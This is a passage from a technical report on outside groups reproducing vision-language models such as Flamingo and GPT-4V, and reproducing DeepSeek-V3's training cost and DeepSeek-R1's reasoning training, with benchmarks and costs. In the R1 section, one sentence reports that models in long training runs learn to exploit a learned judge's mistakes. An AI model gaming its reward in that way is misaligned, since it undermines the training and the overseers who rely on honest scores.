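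## Open versions of Flamingo and GPT-4V

LLaMA's release also helped outsiders rebuild vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in text. DeepMind described one, Flamingo, in a detailed paper in April 2022 but kept its weights, code and data private. OpenAI made GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, available to the public in September 2023 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. Outsiders came close to Flamingo after 14 to 16 months. They beat GPT-4V on some tests after 7 months and in human ratings after about a year.

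### How Flamingo works

DeepMind built Flamingo by joining two models it had already trained, one for images and one for text. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, describe four parts:

1. The **image encoder** turns a picture into a grid of number lists, each describing one area. DeepMind had trained it to match pictures with their captions, then froze it, which means that Flamingo's own training left its weights unchanged.
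2. The **resampler** condenses this grid, whatever its size, into 64 visual tokens, which makes the later steps cheaper.
3. **Gated cross-attention layers** sit between the layers of the language model. They let each text token draw on the 64 visual tokens of the picture that came just before it.
4. The **language model** writes the answer. DeepMind used its Chinchilla models and froze them too.

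The gate protects the language model from the new layers, which start out with random weights. If *x* is the internal representation of a text token, each new layer changes it like this:

x ← x + tanh(α) × CrossAttention(x, picture)

Training starts with α at 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so at first the language model behaves as if the new layers weren't there. As α moves away from 0, the pictures affect its output more.

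Flamingo's training data included 43 million web pages on which pictures and text alternate. DeepMind used each page's HTML to keep the pictures in their original places. It added about 2.1 billion captioned pictures and 27 million short videos. Alayrac and colleagues credit the web pages with Flamingo's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. A user can show Flamingo a few pictures with captions, then a new picture, and it will write a caption in the same style. Given 32 examples, the largest Flamingo, which has 80 billion weights, beat the best specialised models on 6 of 16 tests.

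### OpenFlamingo

A group led by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford released the first OpenFlamingo model on 28 March 2023, 11 months after DeepMind's Flamingo paper. They joined LLaMA 7B to CLIP, an image encoder whose weights OpenAI had made public in 2021. They built on code by two programmers who had already written public versions of Flamingo's architecture. In *Announcing OpenFlamingo*, Awadalla and Gao (2023) thank Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and Antoine Miech, two of Flamingo's creators, for advice.

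That model was an early version, trained on 15 million samples. Five better ones followed on 28 June, each trained on about 180 million samples (Awadalla and Gao, 2023, *OpenFlamingo v2*). In August, *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) reported that the models averaged 80% to 89% of the scores of Flamingo models of similar size on seven tests, with the 9-billion-weight version doing best. None of the five meets Ben Cottier's 2% standard.

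The group had to replace both of DeepMind's main data sources. For the web pages it used Multimodal C4, a public collection that starts from plain text and uses CLIP to estimate which sentence each picture belongs with. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model learned too little about pictures from this text. Half of the sequences had no more than two images, and the long paragraphs between them were easy to predict without using the pictures. The scores fit this explanation. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, OpenFlamingo-9B was slightly ahead of Flamingo-9B with no examples in the prompt (52.7 to 51.8) but well behind with 32 (53.3 to 60.4).

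The choice of language model also made a large difference. In small trials, replacing one of Meta's OPT models with a newer model of about the same size raised the VQAv2 score from 32.8 to 41.9. Nobody outside DeepMind could run the same trial with Chinchilla, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap came from using a different language model.

Flamingo-style models need markers in the text to show where a picture belongs and where its passage ends. Alayrac and colleagues had mentioned in passing that Flamingo learned its end marker. For the two OpenFlamingo models with 4 billion weights, the group had trouble training the markers with the code that split the model across chips, so it left them at their random starting values. These models often did worse than the smaller ones. In a later trial on a tiny model, leaving the markers untrained cut the VQAv2 score from 17.6 to 5.5.

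### IDEFICS and OBELICS

Hugging Face replicated Flamingo at full size. According to Latent Space's *How to train your own Large Multimodal Model*, its team started in March 2023 and released IDEFICS, in versions with 9 billion and 80 billion parameters, that August. The release came 16 months after DeepMind's Flamingo paper.

The team spent two months of that time writing software to collect web pages. *OBELICS* (2023), the paper on the resulting dataset, attributes the lack of replications to missing data, since DeepMind had not released its pages or described in much detail how it chose them. The team began with 41 billion documents from Common Crawl. It removed duplicates, low-quality text and non-English pages, then used the HTML to strip out menus, advertisements and logos while keeping the pictures in order. This left 141 million pages with 353 million images. The team made all of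 this public.

The table compares scores when the prompt contains 32 examples. The last row gives the average ratio of each copy's score to that of the same-size Flamingo model.

| Test | Flamingo 9B | OpenFlamingo 9B | IDEFICS 9B | Flamingo 80B | IDEFICS 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 106.3 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 113.8 | 116.6 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 72.8 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
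| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 60.4 | 53.3 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 51.0 | 42.4 | 49.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 32.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| VizWiz (blind people's photographs) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| HatefulMemes | 63.5 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 70.0 | 52.5 |
| Average share of Flamingo's score | | 87% | 91% | | 97% |

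These percentages hide a clear failure on HatefulMemes, where guessing scores 50. None of the three copies did much better than chance, although Flamingo had partly learned the task. On the other six tests, the large IDEFICS averages 101% of Flamingo's score, but some of this comes from an unfair advantage, since its training data included COCO. VQAv2 and OK-VQA also use COCO's pictures, as a user pointed out in Hugging Face's *Direct Comparison with Flamingo and OpenFlamingo*.

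Victor Sanh, a member of the team, gave a lecture on the problems that researchers usually leave out of papers. *Training an open-access 80 billion parameters vision and language model* (Sanh, 2023) describes runs in which the loss fell, levelled off and then diverged. The team tried cleaner data, a different image encoder and many other settings, but the cause was in the attention step, where the network multiplies a "query" from one token by "keys" from others to decide how much weight to give each. These products had grown so large that nearly all the weight went to a single token. Training became stable when the team rescaled the queries and keys before multiplying them, a method from another published paper.

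Even so, the engineers had to return to an earlier checkpoint 11 times in the 35,000 steps of the largest run. The runs had diverged in bfloat16 but not in FP16, the reverse of what BigScience's experience with BLOOM would suggest. Sanh also reports that the choice of language model affected the final scores, with BLOOM the worst of the four the team compared, and that a larger image encoder and more filtering of OBELICS would have helped.

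OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS share Flamingo's architecture but don't behave alike. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) tested both models by removing the pictures from prompts or swapping them at random. IDEFICS's performance dropped considerably, but OpenFlamingo's fell only slightly, which suggests that OpenFlamingo made little use of how the pictures and text matched. Copying the architecture correctly was therefore not enough to reproduce Flamingo's ability to learn from examples of pictures and text in a prompt.

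### GPT-4V and LLaVA

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes training in a few sentences. OpenAI pretrained the model on text and images from the internet and licensed sources, then adjusted it using human ratings of its answers. The card doesn't give the model's design or size, or the amount of training data. The other publications in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) cover topics such as exam results, the user interface and Microsoft's experiments with the finished model.

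By then outsiders already had a simple design of their own. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia University released LLaVA in April 2023. It has no resampler and no new layers inside the language model. A "projector" converts each list of numbers *v* from the image encoder into a list of the length the language model expects, by multiplying it by a table of learned weights *W*:

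h = W × v

The language model then reads the results as if they were ordinary tokens in front of the question.

The harder part was finding conversations about pictures to train on. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes how the LLaVA team generated them with a version of GPT-4 that couldn't see images. The team gave it written descriptions of pictures and asked for questions and answers, about 150,000 in all. On a test made in a similar way, LLaVA's score was 85.1% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 again worked from written descriptions, so the result doesn't compare LLaVA with GPT-4V.

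LLaVA-1.5 followed in October 2023, with a slightly larger projector and training questions from academic datasets. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that it had the best overall results on 12 benchmarks among the models compared. It matched GPT-4V on simple questions about photographs but was far worse at reading documents. The version with 13 billion weights scored 80.0 on VQAv2, which uses photographs, against 77.2 for GPT-4V, but 30.3 on DocVQA, which uses scanned pages, against 87.2.

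Once GPT-4V was available, developers could also have it write training data directly from images. *To See is to Believe* introduced one such dataset in November 2023, two months after the GPT-4V system card.

### InternVL

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners released InternVL 1.5 in April 2024. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that open models lagged because they were small, saw pictures at low resolution and learned mostly in English. InternVL 1.5 keeps LLaVA's basic design but uses an image encoder with 6 billion weights, about 20 times the usual size, and adds Chinese training data. To read fine print, the model cuts each picture into square tiles and encodes them separately, along with a small copy of the whole picture.

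Chen and colleagues report that InternVL 1.5 beat GPT-4V on six of seven benchmarks. It lost on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, by 45.2 to 56.8. But AI2 later reported much higher GPT-4V scores on two of the six, AI2D (diagrams) and MathVista (mathematics), which would put InternVL behind on both. The difference may come from a newer version of GPT-4V or another way of testing it. InternVL leads by either set of scores on the three tests of reading text, charts and documents, but its training data included questions from the datasets behind all three, as well as several sets of GPT-4V's outputs.

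### Molmo

AI2 and the University of Washington released Molmo in September 2024. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) argues that open models trained on GPT-4V's outputs are in effect distillations of it. Such models don't show whether anyone outside the leading companies knows how to build a good vision-language model from scratch. The team therefore used no data written by other vision-language models.

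The Molmo team needed detailed descriptions of pictures, but people asked to type them write too little and may paste in a chatbot's answer. The team instead asked people to describe each picture aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. The recordings also proved that a person had done the work. A text-only language model then tidied the transcripts. This produced descriptions of 712,000 images, averaging 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO captions. Other workers marked objects in pictures with points, and Molmo learned from this data to count by pointing at each object in turn.

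Deitke and colleagues tested Molmo and other models on 11 benchmarks and had about 870 people choose between pairs of answers. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Model | Released | Average of 11 tests | Human rating | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | 71.1 | 1041 | 63.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | October 2023 | 43.9 | 960 | 37.0 |
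| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 78.5 | 1079 | 69.1 |
| InternVL2 76B | July 2024 | 77.1 | 1018 | 58.2 |
| LLaVA OneVision 72B | August 2024 | 76.6 | 1051 | 56.8 |
| Molmo 7B-O | September 2024 | 74.6 | 1051 | 39.3 |
| Molmo 72B | September 2024 | 81.2 | 1077 | 54.1 |

Open models passed GPT-4V in human ratings in August or September 2024. Molmo 72B's lead was small: 36 points, which means people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. InternVL2 had beaten GPT-4V on the benchmarks but not in the ratings.

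Molmo's benchmark lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from two counting tests, one of which AI2 made. Without them, Molmo and GPT-4o both average 79.6, and GPT-4V averages 74.2. Molmo still scored lower than GPT-4V on the university-level questions in MMMU. Deitke and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of training data on advanced reasoning. On Chatbot Arena, an independent site where users vote on answers, Molmo 72B ranked above every other open model but below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

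The human descriptions were about as useful as a closed model's. When Deitke and colleagues trained a smaller Molmo on GPT-4o's descriptions of the same pictures, it averaged 77.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 76.9 with the human descriptions, and people slightly preferred the GPT-4o version's answers. Copying a closed model was therefore convenient but unnecessary, at least for a group that could pay for hundreds of thousands of recordings.

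Molmo 72B relied partly on undisclosed data. Its language model, Alibaba's Qwen2, and its image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, both have public weights but private training data. Molmo 7B-O, which uses AI2's fully open OLMo instead of Qwen2, still beat GPT-4V on average. In a separate trial, replacing CLIP with a fully open encoder made almost no difference.

### Whether Flamingo's paper shortened the lag

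The dates alone suggest that a detailed paper made little difference. Outsiders took 14 to 16 months to make good copies of Flamingo. Counting from September 2023, they took 7 months to pass GPT-4V on several benchmarks and 11 or 12 to pass it in human ratings. Counting from March 2023, when OpenAI gave selected users access, adds six months to each GPT-4V figure. OpenAI finished training the model in 2022, at least 20 months before open models caught up in the human ratings.

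The groups trying to match GPT-4V had an easier task in several ways than those replicating Flamingo. They could start from much better open language models, learn from GPT-4V's answers and choose any design that scored well. OpenAI hadn't published how GPT-4V was built, but these groups could draw on Flamingo's published method. Latent Space credits Flamingo with inspiring LLaVA and other cheap models that connect an existing image encoder to an existing language model.

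The timing of the Flamingo copies also suggests that outsiders were waiting for materials rather than instructions. The first OpenFlamingo came out about a month after LLaMA, which it used as its language model, and IDEFICS took about five months. Most of the lag had passed before that work began. The Flamingo paper probably shortened the work, because both groups could copy the architecture and check their scores against DeepMind's, but they still needed a language model and web pages to train on.

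By August 2024, most new vision-language models fed visual tokens directly into the language model, as LLaVA does, instead of using Flamingo's design, according to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024). Hugging Face, which had copied Flamingo's design for IDEFICS, also made this change in its successor, Idefics2, which had a tenth as many weights as IDEFICS.

### Open vision-language models in 2026

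Open models still trailed the best closed ones in 2026. The gap was about seven months in Epoch AI's furniture test, but a single test of spatial reasoning is weak evidence about vision in general.

Researchers who study how such models learn often need complete training details more than a high score. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (June 2026) used LLaVA-1.5, by then almost three years old, and the newer LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 because outsiders can fully reproduce the training of both. The settings for LLaVA-1.5 came from a published table, and those for the newer model came from its released training scripts.

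## Reproducing DeepSeek-V3's training efficiency

Outsiders could use DeepSeek-V3 without rebuilding it, but they could also try to match its low training cost. DeepSeek said the final training run cost $5.6 million, and in its own tests the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By May 2025 an outside team could run V3 almost as fast as DeepSeek did. In March 2026 Nvidia engineers reported using public software to train a network of the same design at about 92% of DeepSeek's speed. No outside group appears to have trained a full copy.

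The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the cost down by stage:

| Stage | Chip-hours (H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into a chatbot | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, unlike Meta's engineers with OPT-175B.

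### How the design saves computing power

Most of the saving comes from using only a small part of the network for each token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward step with 257 smaller networks called experts. Every token goes through one shared expert and eight of the other 256. Nobody assigns the experts to subjects. The model learns during training which tokens to send where, using a score *s* for each expert:

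output = x + shared(x) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(x), summed over the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ

Here *x* is the token's internal representation, and *g* is the expert's score divided by the total for the chosen eight. The extra term *b* keeps the experts about equally busy. If tokens kept going to the same few experts, the others would learn little and their chips would sit idle. After each training step, the program lowers *b* by 0.001 for experts that received too many tokens and raises it by 0.001 for those that received too few. Earlier models mostly used a penalty in the loss instead, but too large a penalty can make the model worse.

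DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. At the same chip speed, training Llama on the same amount of text would take nearly ten times as many chip-hours.

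DeepSeek also did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can multiply up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones. 8-bit numbers have so little range that one unusually large value can make the rest of a table round badly. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 values its own scaling factor, so an outlier affects the rounding only in its own group. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, which led to errors of almost 2% in one test. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's program moves the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the network, such as the attention step, in 16 or 32 bits.

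DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and found that moving tokens to the right experts and back took about as long as the computing. If the chips had waited for these transfers, each step would have taken roughly twice as long. The H800 made the problem worse because Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of text into the network from both ends so that the chips compute on one batch while another batch's tokens are being moved. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

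Another feature, latent attention, mainly makes the model cheaper to run. To write a new token, a language model uses numbers it stored for every earlier token. V3 compresses these to 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B.

Outsiders already knew much of this design. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google had used expert layers in a translation model in 2020 and that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. DeepSeek-V2 had already used latent attention. The 8-bit training was newer, at least in public, and Zhao and colleagues write that no open model of this size had used it before.

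### Checking the training time

The usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives the size of the run:

6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so the chips must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second each. An H800 can do at most 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek's own measurements fit this. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. They put the speed at 385 trillion operations a second, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than 340 trillion because they also count the attention step's comparisons between tokens, which the rule of six leaves out.

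DeepSeek's 39% is less than the 47% Meta reported for OPT-175B. DeepSeek also did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, for which the chip's limit is twice as high, so its chips actually ran at less than 39% of their maximum. The low cost comes mostly from the small number of weights V3 uses for each token and doesn't depend on an implausibly efficient cluster.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

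The $5.6 million is a rental price for one successful run. It leaves out salaries as well as DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs.

Some of the test runs were large. To check that 8-bit training did not make models worse, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about 1 trillion tokens and compared them with models trained in 16-bit. The loss differed by less than 0.25%. At the larger size, similar to DeepSeek-V2, an 8-bit run and a 16-bit run together would have taken about 8% as many operations as V3's pretraining.

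Ben Cottier estimates that computing for the whole project cost 1.5 times as much as the final training run for GPT-NeoX-20B, and about four times as much for GPT-3 and OPT-175B. A ratio in that range would put V3's total computing cost at roughly $8 million to $23 million at the same rental price.

As with OPT-175B, buying the cluster would have cost far more than renting it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network like DeepSeek's costs $4,390 per chip, which comes to $9 million for 2,048 chips, more than the cost of the training run. The chips, servers and network together would have cost about $60 million at the prices Cottier and colleagues used for Nvidia's older A100s.

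Much of the dispute over V3's cost comes from comparing the cost of its final training run with a rival's total spending. It is fairer to compare it with the cost of another final run. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, so DeepSeek did about ten times as much computing for less than half the money, though four and a half years later and on much better chips.

### What DeepSeek released

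The report that came with V3's weights in December 2024 describes the 8-bit method, the DualPipe schedule and the communication code in detail, but DeepSeek did not publish the code with it. On 21 February 2025 the company announced that it would open-source five code repositories over the following week, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek announces open source initiative and revealed FlashMLA model* (2025). The descriptions in the table come mainly from *open-infra-index*, DeepSeek's list of the releases.

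| Date in 2025 | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | FlashMLA | Runs latent attention quickly when the model is writing |
| 25 February | DeepEP | Sends tokens to experts on other chips and collects the results |
| 26 February | DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers |
| 27 February | DualPipe | Schedules training so that computing and communication overlap |
| 27 February | EPLB | Decides which busy experts to duplicate, and on which chips to put them |
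| 28 February | 3FS | Stores training data and other files across many machines and reads them quickly |

DeepSeek also published timing records from its own systems, which show how long each operation took and how well communication overlapped with computation. The core of DeepGEMM is about 300 lines of code and reaches up to 1,350 trillion operations a second on Nvidia chips of the H800's generation.

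DeepSeek did not release HAI-LLM, the framework that joins these parts into a complete training program. It also did not release the training text or the software that prepared it. The report says only that this text contained more mathematics and programming than DeepSeek-V2's, covered more languages, and had less repetition.

### Running V3 as fast as DeepSeek

The first clear reproduction was of the system that runs the finished model for users. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, described their version on 5 May 2025, ten weeks after DeepSeek released its first tool. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports tests on 12 servers with eight H100 chips each. Like DeepSeek, the SGLang team used separate servers for reading the user's text and for writing the answer, because reading is limited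 mainly by computing speed and writing by memory.

| System | Input tokens per second per server | Output tokens per second per server |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's public service | about 32,200 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek's timing records | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, measured | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,337 | 17,373 |

SGLang's measured output was faster than DeepSeek's, but on shorter texts, with 2,000 stored tokens compared with DeepSeek's 4,096 or more. A closer comparison comes from simulating V3's ability to guess one extra token ahead. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these guesses are right. SGLang could not yet fully combine this feature with its way of dividing up attention, so the team added dummy operations and assumed that 70% of guesses would succeed. In this simulation, SGLang was 6.6% slower than the speed in DeepSeek's records.

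SGLang processed input 20% slower than DeepSeek. The team attributed this mostly to uneven use of the experts, and the gap shrank to about 6% when it simulated a perfectly even load. It tested input processing and output generation separately, assuming each time that the servers handling the other stage could keep up. SGLang ran on H100s, which have faster links than DeepSeek's H800s and should have helped it. "Nearly as fast" is a fair description of the result, but no single test ran the whole service under DeepSeek's conditions.

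DeepSeek's tools account for much of the speed. Adding EPLB, its load balancer, made prompt processing 1.49 times as fast and text generation 2.54 times as fast, but the SGLang team gave it expert-usage figures that matched the test text, which a real service could not do. DeepGEMM and overlapping two batches account for most of a threefold gain in prompt-processing speed over SGLang's older method.

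The SGLang team had to write its own code to overlap computation with communication, because DeepSeek had released the design but not a version that fitted SGLang. DeepEP makes the CPU wait for the number of tokens arriving from other GPUs. If the program has not already given the GPU other work, the GPU sits idle during this wait and the overlap is lost. The team fixed this by submitting the computation before the wait begins.

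The timing records also helped the SGLang team investigate a slow step. Its step for collecting the experts' results took twice as long as DeepSeek's, which looked like a fault in the communication code. The team suspected that its attention step was finishing early and leaving the next step to wait. When it slowed attention down to DeepSeek's speed, the times matched. Connor Leahy had only the final scores to compare when his copy of GPT-2 went wrong.

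The vLLM project, also open source, later reported 2,200 tokens a second per chip on newer H200s. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 13,386 output tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's GB200 with the experts' weights cut to 4 bits. That was 4.8 times the speed on H100s. DeepEP and EPLB were still in use in June 2026, when LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) described ways to spread the load more evenly for V3 and its successor, DeepSeek V4.

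### Matching the training speed

Public training software took longer to catch up. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, published by Nvidia engineers in March 2026, gives speeds for V3 in Megatron-Core, the company's open training library. The developers of PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, worked with the cloud company Nebius to test V3 in TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training program. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* doesn't say whether its speeds are per chip, but they must be, because otherwise each chip would have handled fewer than four tokens a second.

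| Software | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Trillion operations per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's HAI-LLM | 2,048 H800s | about 1,540 | 385 |
| Megatron-Core | 1,024 H100s | 1,412 | 368 |
| Megatron-Core | 256 GB200s | 4,020 | 1,048 |
| Megatron-Core | 256 GB300s | 4,730 | 1,233 |
| TorchTitan | 256 B200s | 918 | Not given |

The H100 row is the best check on DeepSeek's claim, because the H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips. At Megatron-Core's speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.91 million chip-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported. At $2 per chip-hour, pretraining would cost $5.8 million. The true gap is probably a little wider, because Nvidia's test forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts, which real training does only approximately. Even so, Nvidia, which had no stake in DeepSeek's figure, came close to it with public code.

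These tests show that 2.664 million GPU hours is a believable figure for training on 14.8 trillion tokens. They can't show that DeepSeek used only that many tokens, or what the tokens contained, including whether any came from other companies' models.

Training speed depends heavily on software. TorchTitan handled fewer tokens per chip on B200s than DeepSeek had on chips a generation older. In an undated post, Nvidia reports that TorchTitan's speed on V3 rose roughly sixfold on the same GB300 hardware, and that Megatron-Core reached 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 57% faster than the 1,048 trillion Nvidia's engineers reported in March for the previous generation, the GB200, and some of the gain comes from better software. Nvidia puts the gain at nearly threefold because it compares the new figure with an early GB200 result of 606 trillion. PyTorch also reports that AMD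 and Meta made V3 training 2.77 times as fast on AMD's chips by rewriting low-level code.

### What the code added to the report

PyTorch's test gives the cleanest measurement of how much DeepEP, DeepSeek's tool for sending tokens between chips, speeds up training. TorchTitan trained V3 at 651 tokens a second with the standard method and 859 with DeepEP, a gain of 32%, with nothing else changed. Nvidia's engineers also used DeepEP on the H100s. They estimate that with the standard method, communication between servers would have taken nearly half of each training step.

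The DeepSeek report had already explained how such communication code should work, including how many processing units it needs. A capable team, such as Nvidia's, could have written its own from that description. The release meant that teams didn't each have to do so, much as Megatron-LM had for the groups copying GPT-3. For the newer GB200 chips, Nvidia's engineers used HybridEP, a variant in the same public repository as DeepEP.

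DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for overlapping computation with communication, seems to have mattered less. Nvidia's engineers used their own schedule and still came within 10% of DeepSeek's speed.

The direct speedup from 8-bit numbers was also smaller than the theoretical doubling. When PyTorch used them only for the experts in TorchTitan, speed rose 7%, from 859 to 918 tokens a second. In Megatron-Core on GB200s, the gain was 22%. These tests used newer chips and a slightly different 8-bit format than DeepSeek did, so they can't show exactly how much DeepSeek gained. On H100s, 8-bit numbers also help indirectly by freeing enough memory for the extra storage that overlapping requires.

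### New models instead of a copy

In June's round of an industry speed contest, the cloud company CoreWeave announced that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 in two minutes, using 8,192 of Nvidia's newest chips. That is about 276 chip-hours, roughly a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek's total. The contest measures how fast the machines run, and the result is not a new V3. Under the rules set out by MLCommons (2026), contestants start from DeepSeek's released weights, which the organisers have adapted to a different tokenizer. They then train on C4, an old public collection of web pages, only until the loss falls to 3.6.

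Developers who can afford a run of this size have preferred to train their own models rather than reproduce V3. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Mistral's Large 3 (December 2025) both build on V3's design. This also let Moonshot's users reuse software written for DeepSeek's models. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running K2 on 128 H200 GPUs with the method SGLang had developed for those models two months earlier.

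Trinity Large shows that public training software is enough to finish a large run of this general kind. The model uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights per token and chooses four of 256 experts. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026) reports that the run used only TorchTitan and took a month on 2,048 B300 chips. By the rule of six, it needed about half as many operations as V3. The slides also list problems that no released tool had removed: the team hit faults because it was the first to use its cluster, and a routine PyTorch upgrade reduced training speed by 10%.

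An outside group would gain very little from reproducing V3 exactly. The main practical reason for retraining LLaMA was its licence, but DeepSeek has released V3 under the permissive MIT licence, as a participant noted in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. Groups that want a better model can start from a newer one, or they can train a small version of V3 if they want to study its design. The PyTorch team trained a version with 16 billion weights to check that 8-bit training left the loss unchanged over 1,500 steps.

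A full retraining would show whether 14.8 trillion tokens of public text can produce a model as good as V3, which speed tests can't show. If the copy were worse, the most likely reason would be the private text DeepSeek used. The retraining would take much less time now than it once did. At Megatron-Core's March 2026 speed, 2,048 GB300s would process the same number of tokens in about 18 days.

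## Reproducing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training

In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained from V3 to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. R1 matched o1 on several tests about four months later, and DeepSeek published an outline of how it trained R1. By the end of March, two outside teams had matched one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments, but by May nobody had publicly repeated the full-size training.

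| Test | o1 (December 2024 version) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
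| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's paper on the model. R1 leads on five of the ten tests that have scores for both models and trails on the other five, so "matched" is fair for mathematics and contest programming but not for factual knowledge. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. The table uses the December version of o1, which is newer than the one OpenAI showed in September. R1 was only about five weeks behind the December version.

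### How the training works

DeepSeek first trained a simpler model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Each training step had four parts:

1. The program picked 32 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.
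3. Fixed rules scored every answer, with one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
4. The program adjusted the weights to make the better answers to each question more probable and the worse ones less probable.

DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

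The last part uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024. It compares each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage, *A*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / standard deviation(r)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), normally trains a second network about as large as the model to predict rewards, which takes much more memory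 and computing.

Both algorithms also limit how far the model can move in response to one batch of answers. If *ρ* is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the program maximises:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

"Clip" keeps *ρ* between the two limits. With *ε* at 0.2, a common default, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% does not increase the training objective further.

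R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer and began to include the word "wait" and checks of earlier work. But they mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To train R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on readable examples.

### The first reproductions

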